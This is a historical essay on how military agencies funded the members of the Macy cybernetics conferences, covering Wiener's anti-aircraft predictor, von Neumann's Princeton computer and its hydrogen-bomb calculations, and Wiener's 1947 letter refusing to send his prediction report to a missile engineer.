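# Military Funding, the Macy Conferences and Norbert Wiener's "A Scientist Rebels"

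## The Macy conferences and who paid for their members' research

The Macy conferences on cybernetics were ten meetings run between 1946 and 1953 by the Josiah Macy Jr. Foundation, a private American foundation for medical research. Mathematicians, engineers, physiologists, psychiatrists and social scientists met to discuss feedback, which means using the measured result of an action to correct the next one. A thermostat does this with temperature, as does a person judging distance while reaching for a glass. Norbert Wiener, a mathematician at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) and a founding member of the group, later named the subject cybernetics, the study of control and communication in animals and machines.

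Much of the conferences' subject matter grew out of weapons research in the Second World War, starting with an attempt to shoot down aeroplanes. Some members went on taking military money afterwards, but Wiener refused to give his wartime work to a missile engineer and published his letter of refusal in January 1947. To judge how far the group depended on the armed services, one has to know which agency paid whom, in which years and for what.

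### The anti-aircraft predictor

In September 1940, while Germany was bombing Britain, Wiener offered his services to Vannevar Bush, the engineer in charge of American war research. Bush's new National Defense Research Committee (NDRC) gave him a contract to work on fire control, which means calculating where and when to shoot to hit a moving target. A heavy shell took up to twenty seconds to reach a high-flying plane, so the gunner had to aim ahead of the plane.

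The instruments of the day were designed for straight flight. They measured a plane's position and velocity and pointed the gun where the plane would be after the shell's time of flight if it kept the same velocity. But the people tracking the plane make errors, the air is bumpy, and no pilot holds a perfectly straight line. A small error in the velocity becomes a large error in the predicted position after twenty seconds. Wiener first tried to design an electrical circuit that would approximate shifting a curve forward in time, and tested it on Bush's differential analyzer, a mechanical computer. It predicted well on straight stretches, but overshot wildly when the simulated plane turned, and more elaborate circuits overshot more. Wiener had to trade accuracy against stability, and to find the best balance he needed a numerical measure of prediction error.

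Wiener measured a predictor's performance by its mean squared error, which is the square of the distance between the predicted and actual positions, averaged over time. Counting hits would have been more obvious, but hits are whole numbers, and the calculus he wanted to use does not work well on them. Wiener (1942) described the faults of this choice in *Statistical Method of Prediction in Fire Control*, his final report to the NDRC. A shell that bursts a hundred yards from the target is as wasted as one that bursts a mile away, but the squared error counts the mile as far worse. He treated any burst within forty yards as a kill, yet the squared error still falls as the burst gets closer. He kept the measure because he had found no way of treating hits directly that gave him a problem he could solve.

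The method itself is simple to describe. Note the plane's position every second. Multiply each of the last eleven positions by a fixed weight, and add up the results to get the predicted position. Choose the weights beforehand, from a record of earlier flight, so that the average squared miss over that record is as small as possible. Write x(t) for the measured position along one axis at second t, and s(t) for the true position, so that x is s plus tracking error. The prediction twenty seconds ahead is

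p(t + 20) = w₀x(t) + w₁x(t − 1) + … + w₁₀x(t − 10)

and the weights w₀ to w₁₀ are those that minimise the average of

[s(t + 20) − p(t + 20)]²

Setting the derivative with respect to each weight to zero gives eleven linear equations, one for each k from 0 to 10:

w₀R(k) + w₁R(k − 1) + … + w₁₀R(k − 10) = C(20 + k)

Here R(m) is the average product of two measured positions m seconds apart, and C(m) is the average product of a true position and the position measured m seconds before it. The method uses only these averages and no information about aerodynamics or tactics. Wiener worked with the changes in position from one second to the next, which leaves ten unknowns and makes the weights add up to one. To separate true flight from tracking error, he used a gap he found in the data at a period of about 13.5 seconds, and attributed the slower swings to the plane and the quicker ones to the tracker.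 The Soviet mathematician Andrei Kolmogorov had worked out an essentially similar theory somewhat earlier, but Wiener learned of it only when his own was well under way.

Wiener's engineer, Julian Bigelow, built a laboratory test in which an operator chased a moving spot of light across a wall, using a control designed to mislead him. Their predictor forecast the resulting tracks well. In the summer of 1942 the NDRC asked for evidence from real aircraft, and the Army's anti-aircraft board supplied two recorded flights, courses 303 and 304. The competing "memory-point" method, which any engineer could build, extended a line from the plane's position ten seconds earlier through its present position.

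Wiener had calculated his weights from course 303. On that course, his predictions were closer than the rival's 67% of the time but scored only 43 hits to 41. On course 304, with the same weights, they scored 48 hits to the rival's 53. A second attempt in January 1943 used the full statistical method to correct the straight-line one. It scored 72 hits over both courses, against 77 for the plain ten-second line.

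The predictor never went into combat because Wiener advised against building it. He attributed the failure mainly to the twenty seconds in which a plane may change its path, whether or not the pilot means it to. He concluded that existing equipment was already close to the best possible, and that effort should go into producing it faster and making it simpler to use. His mathematics would probably have helped at shorter ranges, but the light automatic guns used there fired tracer, so gunners could see where their shots went, and an elaborate instrument made little sense for a portable gun. A sound design would also have needed dozens and perhaps hundreds of recorded flights, which would have taken too long to be useful in the war.

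Later accounts tend to make the machine sound more impressive than this. *The Ontology of the Enemy* (Najafi and Galison, 2003), an interview with the historian Peter Galison, describes officials who found the machine's predictions over a few seconds uncanny, and a device that learned each pilot's habits afresh. In the tests of December 1942, however, Wiener fixed the weights from one flight and applied them to another. The poor result on course 304 does fit Galison's remark that data from one pilot worked badly for the next.

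The theory outlasted the device. NDRC officials wrote in their covering note that it would "doubtless" find other uses, and by 1950 engineers were extending it for an Air Force laboratory. *An Extension of Wiener's Theory of Prediction* (1950) also states the theory's main limit: its predictions are optimal only for a stationary series, one whose statistics stay the same over time, and many series in practice are not stationary. The path of a bomber whose pilot starts to dodge is one example.

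### From prediction to purpose

From the ground it made no difference whether a plane swayed because of the pilot, the rudder or the wind. Wiener therefore treated pilot and plane as a single servomechanism, a device that corrects its own motion by feedback, and later treated the gunner on his own side the same way. In 1943 he, Bigelow and the physiologist Arturo Rosenblueth published "Behavior, Purpose and Teleology", which extended this analysis to behaviour in general. They called behaviour purposeful if an observer may interpret it as directed to a goal, and they defined a goal as a final condition in which the behaving object reaches a definite relation, in time or space, to some other object or event. Purpose in this sense does not require a mental state. They also applied the idea of overshoot to medicine, comparing a patient with damage to the cerebellum, whose hand swings more and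 more widely on the way to the mouth, to a machine with badly adjusted feedback.

The philosopher Richard Taylor objected in 1950 that the definition of purpose excluded nothing. A clock that breaks down at midnight on New Year's Eve would count as purposeful, and so would a brick that falls on a passer-by. Najafi and Galison report that Wiener and a co-author accepted a loaded roulette wheel as purposeful but called it passive, unlike a guided missile or a predictor. Taylor seems to be right about the definition alone, but the idea holds up if purpose also requires feedback, because a brick does not correct its fall.

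### The ten meetings

Rosenblueth had already presented these ideas in May 1942, at a small Macy Foundation meeting. His listeners included Warren McCulloch, a neuropsychiatrist who modelled nerve cells as logical switches; the anthropologists Margaret Mead and Gregory Bateson; and Frank Fremont-Smith of the foundation. When the war ended, they and others persuaded the foundation to pay for a series of meetings, which McCulloch chaired. The first was in New York on 8 and 9 March 1946. There were three more by October 1947, and then one each spring until the tenth, in Princeton in April 1953. The title changed several times before the members adopted Wiener's word "cybernetics" at the sixth meeting, in March 1949.

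The conferences had a core group of regular members, and guests came for single meetings. The American Society for Cybernetics' *The Macy Conferences* lists 21 core members for the first conference. Four were mathematicians (Wiener, John von Neumann, Walter Pitts and Leonard Savage) and one, Bigelow, was an electrical engineer. The other sixteen came mostly from the life and social sciences (physiology, psychiatry, psychology, anthropology, sociology and ecology), and one, F. S. C. Northrop, was a philosopher. At that meeting, von Neumann described digital computers, the neurophysiologist Rafael Lorente de Nó described nerve cells, and the psychoanalyst Lawrence Kubie spoke on compulsive repetition in neurosis.

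The Macy Foundation, whose business was medicine, paid for the meetings. The University of Illinois Archives' *The Cybernetics "Thought Collective"* names it as host of all ten. Who paid for the members' laboratories is a separate question.

### Who paid for the laboratories

Military patronage here means that the armed services, or agencies that served their programmes, paid for research, whether or not it was secret. In the 1930s, before the war, the Navy was already paying for work on servomechanisms at MIT and sending its officers there as graduate students, according to *Military Roots*, a history of the computer's origins. The war changed the scale of this patronage and produced a new kind of contract.

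Before 1940, a military service that wanted a device generally ordered one. Bush persuaded the military to let civilian scientists decide how to reach a goal, and to pay their universities' costs for the work. The NDRC's account describes contracts that allowed "maximum flexibility of scientific effort", with a separate office to handle patents, vouchers and clearances. In his memoir *In War and Peace*, Stever (2002), a physicist who worked on radar and missiles, credits this arrangement with setting the peacetime pattern, in which the government paid and professors and their students did the work. Bush then insisted on closing his wartime organisation, which left the services to find their own way of funding research.

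The Navy moved first, when Congress created the Office of Naval Research (ONR) in 1946 to "plan, foster, and encourage scientific research" in the interest of naval power and national security. Professors could propose projects, and the Navy would pay their universities for the work, often without having a weapon in mind or restricting publication. Wang's *The politics of big science in the Cold War* describes how ONR soon controlled nearly all government funding for nuclear physics and for much other science. The Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), the civilian agency that ran nuclear weapons development from 1947, became its rival and by the mid-1950s dominated high-energy physics. Scientists complained of the AEC's red tape and close management. Stanford physicists seeking a new accelerator in the 1950s privately preferred ONR because it gave universities more freedom.

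The joint-service contract was a third arrangement, and it mattered most to cybernetics. The Army, the Navy and later the Air Force pooled money to support one laboratory's general programme, and the laboratory's director divided it among projects. Such contracts largely funded MIT's Research Laboratory of Electronics, which took over people and equipment from the wartime radar laboratory in 1946 and did mostly open work. MIT also used military money to develop weapons, through a guided-missile programme for the Navy's Bureau of Ordnance, with Stever as its executive officer.

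The usual figures for military funding come from the historian Paul Forman. David Kaiser (2020), a historian of physics at MIT, reports Forman's finding that defence agencies, including the AEC, supplied 96% of the money for basic physics research at American universities in 1949 and 98% in 1954. The total had meanwhile grown 25-fold in about fifteen years. The defence share rose even though Congress had set up a civilian alternative, the National Science Foundation, in 1950. Kevles, in *Cold war and hot physics*, puts federal spending on research and development of every kind at about a billion dollars a year by the late 1940s, mainly through the Department of Defense and the AEC.

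These percentages are for physics, and most of the Macy group were not physicists. The 96% figure should not be applied to psychoanalysis or ecology, so the members' funding has to be examined person by person.

### Six members and guests

Claude Shannon and Savage both did war work. *Datum for its Own Annihilation* (Mindell 1996), a history of feedback engineering, records that Shannon, the Bell Telephone Laboratories mathematician who founded information theory, worked on control systems during the war. He also wrote a classified memorandum on the mathematics of cryptography in 1945 and openly published a version of it in 1949. His 1948 theory of communication was company research published in the company's own journal, though Bell Laboratories also held military contracts, including one for the Nike anti-aircraft missile. Savage spent the last part of the war in the Statistical Research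 Group at Columbia University, which solved weapons problems for the NDRC in secret. The group's head, W. Allen Wallis, was on the distribution list for Wiener's report on the predictor. None of this shows that the services paid for Savage's research after 1945.

J. C. R. Licklider has the most continuous record of military funding. He was a psychologist of hearing who spoke as a guest at the 1950 meeting about how well people understand distorted speech. He had begun that research during the war at Harvard's Psycho-Acoustic Laboratory, where the NDRC wanted to know how airmen could hear orders over engine noise. After the war ONR took over as a sponsor, and the results appeared in ordinary journals. In 1950 he moved to MIT, and from 1951 he did classified work on air defence, which the Air Force largely paid for.

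The Navy's interests extended to anthropology. Mead's war work was civilian, running a National Research Council committee on food habits, but from 1947 ONR paid for Research in Contemporary Cultures, a large project at Columbia to study foreign societies that the researchers could not visit. The anthropologist Ruth Benedict began it, and Mead directed it after Benedict's death in 1948. Mead also led a study of Soviet attitudes to authority for the RAND Corporation, a research institute that the Air Force funded, and she published both studies.

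McCulloch, the chairman, had military funding for only the last of the ten meetings. He worked at the University of Illinois medical school in Chicago until 1952, then joined the Research Laboratory of Electronics at MIT, where the joint-service contract supported him. The work was open, and when he and three colleagues published their well-known study of the frog's eye in 1959, they thanked the Army, the Navy and the Air Force for part of the money.

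Harold Abramson, a physician who had served in the Army's Chemical Warfare Service during the war, attended the 1949 meeting as a guest. In 1953 the Central Intelligence Agency began secretly funding his experiments with LSD under its MKULTRA programme. People sometimes cite him as evidence that the conferences had a secret sponsor, but the agency's funding began four years after his only recorded attendance and has no bearing on who paid for that meeting.

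Of these six, three had postwar military support for their own research while the conferences were running, though McCulloch's overlapped with them for about a year. Von Neumann, whose computer had several military sponsors, is a fourth. Researchers have also looked most closely at the members with the most military ties. They have found no postwar military link for Northrop, Kubie or the ecologist G. Evelyn Hutchinson, but this is weak evidence that none existed, because the accounts of the group by the American Society for Cybernetics and the University of Illinois Archives don't list sponsors. It is fair to say that "many" of the mathematicians and engineers, and of the people who worked at MIT, had military support, but "several" is safer for the membership as a whole.

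### Whether the money changed the science

Forman thought American physicists had only "the illusion of autonomy". They believed they were following their curiosity, he argued, while their sponsors' needs determined which fields grew. In the words that Wang quotes, they were "far more used by" American society than using it. The historian Stuart Leslie reached a similar judgement about MIT and Stanford. Understanding Society's *Science policy and the Cold War* (2017) summarises his view as being that military priorities all but guaranteed that research would take directions it would not otherwise have taken.

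Daniel Kevles disputes the view that military funding distorted physics. He argues that physics became more diverse under military patronage, and that most physicists welcomed the arrangement and were content to contribute to national security, especially after the Korean War began. His deeper objection is that calling research "distorted" requires knowing its undistorted course, and physics has never had a course independent of the people who paid for it. Historians still disagree on this point, according to an essay in the online magazine Berfrois.

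The history of feedback gives Kevles some support, because there was no disinterested science of feedback for the NDRC to divert. Mindell traces four separate traditions of control engineering before 1940: naval gunnery, the Sperry company's instruments, telephone amplifiers at Bell Laboratories, and electric power systems at MIT. Two of the four served civilian industry, and all of them had customers.

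Yet a version of Forman's claim still holds even if research was never pure, because funding determines how many people learn to think in a certain way. By 1945, Galison points out in his interview with Najafi, thousands of engineers and scientists had worked with feedback and with sealed units they knew only by their inputs and outputs. Radar alone had cost two billion dollars. When Wiener described a person as a self-correcting machine, a large audience already understood him. Galison declines to say that cybernetics could only have arisen this way, and that caution seems right. The Navy's money allowed Mead's project to be as large as it was, and the choice of countries to study plainly suited the Navy. We cannot tell from the contracts whether she would have reached different conclusions about those countries on a foundation's grant.

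## John von Neumann's computer and weapons work

Von Neumann did more weapons work than anyone else in the Macy core group, some of it within weeks of the meetings. He was a mathematician from Budapest who became a professor at the private Institute for Advanced Study in Princeton in 1933. During the war he became a consultant to Los Alamos, the secret laboratory in New Mexico that designed the atomic bombs.

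Von Neumann's main contribution at Los Alamos was to the implosion bomb, the type dropped on Nagasaki. In this design, high explosive surrounds a ball of plutonium and squeezes it until an explosive chain reaction can begin. In the autumn of 1943 von Neumann argued that a stronger charge would compress the metal itself, so a bomb would need less of it. He then helped to design the shaped charges that made the shock wave converge evenly. Los Alamos calculated the shock wave's progress on IBM punched-card machines, and the first such calculation took about three months.

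In the summer of 1944 von Neumann met Herman Goldstine, an Army mathematician, on a railway platform in Maryland. Goldstine told him that the Army was paying the University of Pennsylvania to build ENIAC, an electronic computer for calculating artillery tables. It would do 333 multiplications a second. Von Neumann arranged for Los Alamos to use it first, for hydrogen bomb calculations.

### Why a hydrogen bomb needed a computer

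A fission bomb explodes when enough uranium or plutonium comes together. A hydrogen bomb fuses light nuclei, which requires heating the fuel to tens or hundreds of millions of degrees. In the 1940s design championed by the physicist Edward Teller, called the Super, an atomic bomb would ignite a cylinder of deuterium (heavy hydrogen) and the burning would spread along it. Fusion heats the fuel, but the fuel also loses energy by radiating, warming the walls and flying apart. Teller's first estimates left out one large loss, in which hot electrons give up energy to passing light. Early in 1944 Teller, von Neumann and Jane Roberg calculated this loss and concluded that pure deuterium would not ignite directly. They hoped that adding tritium, a rare and very expensive form of hydrogen, would help.

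No simple formula can predict whether such a fuel will burn, because its temperature, density and speed affect one another. Hotter fuel fuses faster but also expands faster, and expansion slows the fusion. Researchers can instead calculate the burn in small time steps. They divide the fuel into thin slices and record the temperature, density and speed of each. For the next tiny fraction of a second, they work out how much of each slice burns, how much energy it loses or passes to its neighbours, and how far it moves, then repeat the calculation from the new values.

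For example, dividing the fuel into 100 slices and calculating 1,000 steps, with 50 multiplications per slice at each step, would require five million multiplications. A person doing one every ten seconds on a desk calculator would need about seven working years. ENIAC's circuits could do them in about four hours. Dividing the fuel in two directions instead of one would multiply the work by 100. Fitzpatrick reports in *Teller's Technical Nemeses* that von Neumann estimated the calculations for the Super would take 100 people four years by hand.

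ENIAC was fast enough to be useful, but it could hold only twenty ten-digit numbers in its working memory. The data for the Super took about a million punched cards. The calculation ran for about six weeks in December 1945 and January 1946, and tested only whether the fuel would ignite, not whether the burning would spread. To fit the problem into the machine, the physicists reduced it to one dimension and left out several effects, including the energy loss that had ruled out pure deuterium. They wrote afterwards that much of the time should be "written off to education".

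The first Macy meeting opened weeks after that run ended. Von Neumann could speak there about digital computers because the Army had shown ENIAC to the public in February 1946, but the machine's first problem was secret. In April he attended a three-day conference at Los Alamos on the results of that problem. The conference report, which he signed, stated that a hydrogen bomb could probably be built and would work. Robert Serber, a physicist who was there, found the conclusion incredible. He and Teller agreed on softer wording, but Serber later found that the final version did not include it.

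Klaus Fuchs, a German-born physicist who had come with the British team, also attended. That May he and von Neumann filed a secret patent application for a way of igniting the Super, in which radiation from the atomic bomb would heat and compress a small charge of fuel. Fuchs was a Soviet spy, though nothing suggests that von Neumann knew. In *Science, technology, arms*, the mathematician Roger Godement, a critic of military science, writes that Fuchs most probably passed on what Los Alamos knew about the hydrogen bomb up to April 1946.

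### Who paid for the Princeton computer

Late in 1945 von Neumann began planning a computer of his own. He told the Institute's director, Frank Aydelotte, that it would cost about $100,000 a year for three years. Dyson recounts in *An Artificially Created Universe* that von Neumann argued a purely scientific organisation should build it, because government laboratories built machines for narrow purposes and companies would be tied to their past methods. Many of his colleagues disliked the plan. The mathematicians expected people to leave applied work when the war ended, and the project would triple their school's budget.

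Aydelotte also offered the Institute's woods as a site for a new nuclear research laboratory. Albert Einstein, a professor there, objected to the laboratory because of "the dangers of secret war work" and feared that such projects would encourage ideas of preventive war. The laboratory went elsewhere, but Aydelotte and von Neumann hoped that the computer would lead to more government contracts, so Einstein's worry applied to it too.

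Most of the money came from the Army, ONR and, from about 1948, the AEC, according to the Institute for Advanced Study's *Finding Aid for Director's Office*. The Institute gave some money, staff and a building. The electronics company RCA worked on a memory tube but gave no money. By 1950, according to *Military Roots*, the projected total cost was about $650,000, roughly twice von Neumann's first figure. This was still cheap for a military computer. MIT's Whirlwind, which began as a flight simulator for the Navy, received $1.2 million for the 1949 financial year alone. The finding aid lists the Institute's contracts without their amounts, so it does not show how much each sponsor paid.

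The sponsors of von Neumann's computer wanted different things. Army Ordnance, which had paid for ENIAC, needed ballistics calculations, and its proving ground at Aberdeen acquired a machine of von Neumann's design. The AEC wanted computers for its own laboratories, and Los Alamos, Argonne and Oak Ridge all built versions of it. The Navy had an obvious use for better weather forecasts, and the papers for one ONR contract list the project's meteorologists.

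Von Neumann hired Julian Bigelow as chief engineer in 1946 on Wiener's recommendation. Bigelow had built Wiener's anti-aircraft predictor. Estrin's *A Description of the Electronic Computer at the Institute for Advanced Studies* credits him with directing the work, which about five engineers carried out over six years. When RCA's storage tube was late, the engineers stored the numbers as spots of charge on forty ordinary cathode-ray tubes. The finished machine had 2,300 vacuum tubes, compared with ENIAC's 18,000, but could hold 1,024 numbers of forty binary digits and fetch any of them in 24 microseconds. Bigelow remained an active Macy member throughout, and questioned speakers at the ninth meeting in 1952.

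The computer's design was public, although some of the problems it ran were secret. Von Neumann, Goldstine and the logician Arthur Burks issued their plan in June 1946, and Bigelow and three colleagues followed with an engineering report in January 1947. The funding contracts provided for sending working drawings to five other centres, and groups in Sweden, Israel and Australia built machines from the published design.

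### What it calculated

The Princeton computer was years late, and von Neumann kept consulting for Los Alamos in the meantime. From 1947 he helped the physicist Robert Richtmyer plan a detailed calculation of an atomic explosion, with a team in Princeton that included his wife, Klári. Shock waves are hard to calculate step by step because the pressure jumps suddenly from one slice to the next. Von Neumann and Richtmyer added an artificial friction that spreads the jump over several slices. They published this method in 1950, although they had developed it for bombs. In March 1950 the team began running the explosion calculation on an IBM computer on public display in Madison Avenue, New York, because the Princeton computer was still not ready.

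By then the hydrogen bomb had become urgent. The Soviet Union had tested an atomic bomb in August 1949, and President Truman announced in January 1950 that work on the hydrogen bomb would continue. The mathematicians Stanislaw Ulam and C. J. Everett did calculations by hand and slide rule for the Super, the hydrogen bomb design then under study, and a new ENIAC calculation followed. Both results were discouraging. Early in 1951 Ulam and Teller found a different design, which Fitzpatrick points out was also easier to calculate.

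The Princeton computer therefore came too late to decide the fate of the Super or to help find its replacement. Its first large job, in the summer of 1951, was a thermonuclear calculation for Los Alamos, which Bigelow recalled ran day and night for about sixty days. The Los Alamos version, called MANIAC, was ready in the spring of 1952 and was used on the new design before the test that November, which released about ten megatons. The decisive idea came before the computer, and other computers shared the work, so PBS's *How the nuclear bomb gave us the computer* overstates the case when it says von Neumann's design gave "life to the hydrogen bomb".

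It is less clear how much of the machine's time went to weapons. Nathanson (2023), in *Three Questions About John von Neumann*, writes that much of the programming was for hydrogen bombs. He quotes Theodore Taylor, a Los Alamos bomb designer, who said the objective was "pretty specifically" to compute how material and radiation flow together in such a weapon. But Estrin reported in 1952 that most of the computing time since January had gone to weather problems from the meteorologist Jule Charney's group. The two accounts are compatible, since Estrin was counting only a few months, after the long run for Los Alamos, and was writing for an open audience. Taylor was describing why the weapons designers wanted a computer, not how many hours each group used it.

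The same machine suited both purposes because a weather forecast has the same form as a bomb calculation, dividing the air into cells and advancing them all by small steps. The machine was also used for odder science. In March 1953 the mathematical biologist Nils Barricelli filled its memory with random numbers and set them to reproduce and compete, to see if anything like evolution would occur. The physicist Freeman Dyson recalled that von Neumann's mathematician colleagues knew some of the work was classified, and opposed it.

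### Missiles and the Atomic Energy Commission

As von Neumann's government work grew, he came to the Macy meetings less often. He missed the sixth, in March 1949, but sent a message arguing that the brain had too few nerve cells to account for what people can do. By 1951 he had dropped out. McCulloch told the members in 1952 that secrecy was preventing von Neumann from presenting relevant work.

Von Neumann gave his most influential advice after the last Macy conference. In late 1953 the Air Force asked him to chair a committee on long-range missiles, which reported in February 1954. The Air Force had wanted its planned Atlas missile to land within 1,500 feet of the target. The committee thought two or three nautical miles would be enough, because a hydrogen bomb destroys such a large area. Newer bombs were also light enough for a smaller rocket to carry. The committee recommended an urgent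 programme, and the Air Force made Atlas a priority that year. In March 1955 von Neumann became one of the AEC's five commissioners. That August doctors found that he had cancer, and he died in February 1957.

### His reasons

Von Neumann had lived through Hungary's short-lived communist government in 1919 and told the Senate in 1955 that he had been violently opposed to Marxism for as long as he could remember. In November 1951 he wrote to Lewis Strauss, a former AEC commissioner, that the conflict with the Soviet Union would very probably end in total war and that the United States should arm as fast as it could.

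People often quote von Neumann as calling for a preventive war, an attack on the Soviet Union before it could strike back. "If you say why not bomb them tomorrow, I say why not today?" he supposedly remarked in 1950. Nathanson traces the words to Clay Blair's obituary of him in *Life* magazine, published in February 1957. Because the quotation is second-hand and appeared seven years later, when von Neumann could no longer correct it, its exact wording deserves little weight. There is better evidence that he held the view. His biographer Ananyo Bhattacharya says he favoured a surprise attack from about 1946. Nathanson agrees, and writes that von Neumann gave up the idea once the Soviet Union could retaliate. From then on he relied on deterrence, which means having enough weapons to answer any attack so that nobody gains by starting one.

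He gave a more general defence in "Can We Survive Technology?", an essay for *Fortune* in June 1955. He argued that useful and dangerous techniques are too closely entangled for anyone to ban only the dangerous ones. Weather research was one of his examples, since anyone who understood the climate well enough to improve it could also use it as a weapon. He thought that secrecy would not hold for long and that banning whole fields would mean giving up science. "For progress there is no cure," he wrote, and he put his hope in patience and day-to-day good judgement.

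This is a good argument against prohibiting a field of knowledge, but a weaker defence of any one person's work. Even if somebody will eventually build a weapon, a particular scientist does not have to help, and refusing may delay it. The Super made little progress for years partly because Los Alamos was short of staff and computers.

### Critics and defenders

The historian Steve Heims made the best-known case against von Neumann in *John von Neumann and Norbert Wiener* (1980). Heims thought that von Neumann treated technical advance as something outside human choice, assumed the worst of opponents, and was too comfortable among powerful men to question what they wanted. In Heims's view, such advice as von Neumann's helped drive the arms race that von Neumann already expected.

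Some of von Neumann's contemporaries had the same secret information and reached a different conclusion. In October 1949 the AEC's scientific advisers, among them Robert Oppenheimer and Enrico Fermi, unanimously opposed developing the hydrogen bomb. They wrote that using it would mean deciding "to slaughter a vast number of civilians". They wanted more atomic bombs instead, which they thought would be enough to deter the Soviet Union, and they hoped that American restraint would set an example. Dean Acheson, the secretary of state, asked how anyone could persuade "a paranoid adversary" to disarm by example.

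Von Neumann's defenders can answer that his fear of the Soviet Union was common. Fermi and the physicist Hans Bethe had both opposed the hydrogen bomb, but worked on it after the Korean War began in 1950. Nathanson asks whether von Neumann was evil, and replies that there was more than one ethical choice and that von Neumann chose honourably to work on the hardest policy problems of his time. This is a fair answer to the charge that he was uniquely reckless in building weapons. It is a weaker defence of his support for preventive war, because a scientist could agree that the Soviet Union was dangerous, and even help to build the bomb, without wanting to attack first.

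Godement also complains about how such judgements spread. Herbert York, who became the first head of the second American weapons laboratory at about thirty, later said he had joined the project partly because von Neumann, Bethe and Fermi were already on it. He was not cleared to read the advisers' 1949 report, and first read it in 1974. At the time, he knew the advisers' objections only from Teller and the physicist Ernest Lawrence, who considered those objections foolish.

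## Wiener's 1947 letter and the replies to it

Wiener had no part in building the atomic bomb, although the chemist Harold Urey asked him during the war for help with separating uranium isotopes. Wiener was busy with his anti-aircraft predictor, showed little enthusiasm, and heard no more about it. In his memoir, *I Am a Mathematician*, Wiener (1956) recalled that he was glad afterwards to have had no share in the responsibility.

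The bombing of Hiroshima in August 1945 still shook Wiener. He was relieved that the war had ended without an invasion of Japan, but he distrusted the people who had decided to use the bomb. They had spent billions of dollars and would have to justify it to Congress, so they had a personal interest in showing that the bomb had ended the war. He was most troubled that a few thousand people could now threaten to destroy millions at little immediate risk to themselves, when earlier great wars had needed the sustained effort of millions.

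Wiener wrote this a decade later, and his letters from the autumn of 1945 are better evidence of what he felt at the time. In October he told Giorgio de Santillana, a historian of science at MIT, that he had suffered "an acute attack of conscience" since the bomb fell. He was thinking of giving up research because he knew no way to publish his inventions and keep them out of the wrong hands. That autumn he wrote a resignation letter to MIT's president. According to the encyclopedia entry *Wiener, Norbert*, he complained in it that scientists had become the armourers of the military and had no control over their research. He may never have sent it, and he stayed at MIT.

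### The request from Boeing

In 1946 an engineer working on guided missiles asked Wiener for a copy of a paper that Wiener had written for the NDRC, the wartime research committee. *The Atlantic Monthly* printed Wiener's reply in January 1947 and described the man only as a research scientist at "a great aircraft corporation". Triclot, in *Norbert Wiener's politics and the history of cybernetics*, identifies the company as Boeing. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Scientists, Politics, and the Bomb* attributes the request to the Air Force instead. The *Atlantic* account is much closer to the event, and the confusion is understandable because aircraft companies were developing missiles for the Army Air Forces.

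Wiener did not give the paper's title in his reply. It was almost certainly his classified report on a general theory of prediction, which engineers nicknamed the "Yellow Peril" for its yellow cover and difficult mathematics. IEEE Technology and Society Magazine (2015) lists it as NDRC Report 370, dated 1 February 1942. The report was more useful to engineers than Kolmogorov's similar theory because it showed how to find the predictor with the smallest average error, whereas Kolmogorov had only calculated that error. Wiener made this comparison in a passage that Cao (2025) quotes in *How Large Language Models (LLMs) Extrapolate*.

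Wiener showed his reply to a colleague with a flair for journalism, who suggested sending it to the *Atlantic*. Wiener later remarked that he had been taking on a deep moral commitment while his colleague risked nothing, and that he might have hesitated if he had thought it through. His memoir puts this episode before Hiroshima, in a chain of events that began in the autumn of 1944. That order must be wrong, because he mentions Hiroshima and Nagasaki in the letter.

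### The argument

In *A Scientist Rebels*, Wiener (1947) told the engineer that he was free to request the report from the government, which owned it. Wiener then explained why he would not supply it himself. Scientists customarily gave information to anyone who seriously wanted it, but Wiener argued that the atomic bombings had shown that to provide scientific information "is not a necessarily innocent act". In his view, a scientist whose results can decide who lives or dies has to consider what the person asking will do with them.

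Wiener also opposed military secrecy. During the war, the services had restricted what scientists could tell colleagues on related projects, and sometimes on the same project. He thought that continuing this in peacetime would make scientists totally irresponsible and eventually kill science. He did not explain why, but presumably scientists who see only one piece of a project cannot judge its purpose. He added that the scientists who built the atomic bomb had ended up giving unlimited power to the people they least trusted with it.

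Wiener admitted that he was now censoring his own ideas, "but I will not accept a censorship in which I do not participate". Opposing secrecy is consistent with withholding a report if what matters is who decides. An author who refuses a request keeps the decision and the responsibility for it, while classification gives the decision to an official. But the engineer goes without the report either way, and if every author vetted every reader, science would lose its free exchange just as surely as under military rules.

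The next and weakest step in Wiener's argument was his claim that guided missiles could only "kill foreign civilians indiscriminately" and would give American civilians no protection. He could not imagine them doing anything except extending the kamikaze way of fighting to whole nations. Yet two years earlier the Applied Physics Laboratory of Johns Hopkins University had begun work on a missile for shooting down aircraft. *Annotated Bumblebee Initial Report* (Berl, 1982) traces the Talos anti-aircraft missile and several later ones to that assignment. Such a missile could also correct its course as the plane turned, which offered a way around the problem that Wiener's own predictor had failed to solve.

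Boeing also had an anti-aircraft missile project, GAPA (Ground-to-Air Pilotless Aircraft), which began test launches in Utah in 1946. A theory for predicting an aeroplane's path would obviously have been relevant to it. Neither Wiener's letter nor Triclot's account connects the engineer to GAPA, so Wiener may have been refusing to help with a defensive weapon, but this is unproved.

Wiener could reasonably have made the narrower claim that missiles gave civilians little protection against an atomic attack. One plane with an atomic bomb can destroy a city, so a defence that stops nine bombers out of ten may still fail, and nobody in 1947 could shoot down a ballistic rocket like the German V-2.

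Wiener did not expect his refusal to stop anyone. The engineer could get the report elsewhere with enough effort, so Wiener was protesting only "pro forma". He was pleased that the report was hard to find, because this gave him an occasion to raise the moral question. He said he did not expect to publish any further work "which may do damage in the hands of irresponsible militarists", and that he was showing the letter to other scientists so they could decide for themselves how to answer similar requests.

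### The Harvard symposium

Wiener was less strict about giving talks than about sending out reports. In December 1946 he described his prediction theory at a Princeton conference for the university's bicentenary. He knew the theory could have military uses, but counted on the abstractness of his talk and "the natural inertia of many of my colleagues" to keep anyone from applying it quickly.

Wiener had also promised a paper to a symposium on computing machines that Howard Aiken was organising at Harvard with the Navy's Bureau of Ordnance. Then a former MIT colleague, without asking him, recommended him to head or advise a computing project in California. The project came under a civilian agency, the National Bureau of Standards, but Wiener expected the armed services to take up its whole capacity for years. The post would also have meant secrecy and a police examination of his opinions. He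 turned it down, though he admitted he would probably have done so anyway, since he did not fancy himself as an administrator. About two weeks before the symposium, he told Aiken that he "could not accept one sort of a military association and reject another", and asked to be released from his talk.

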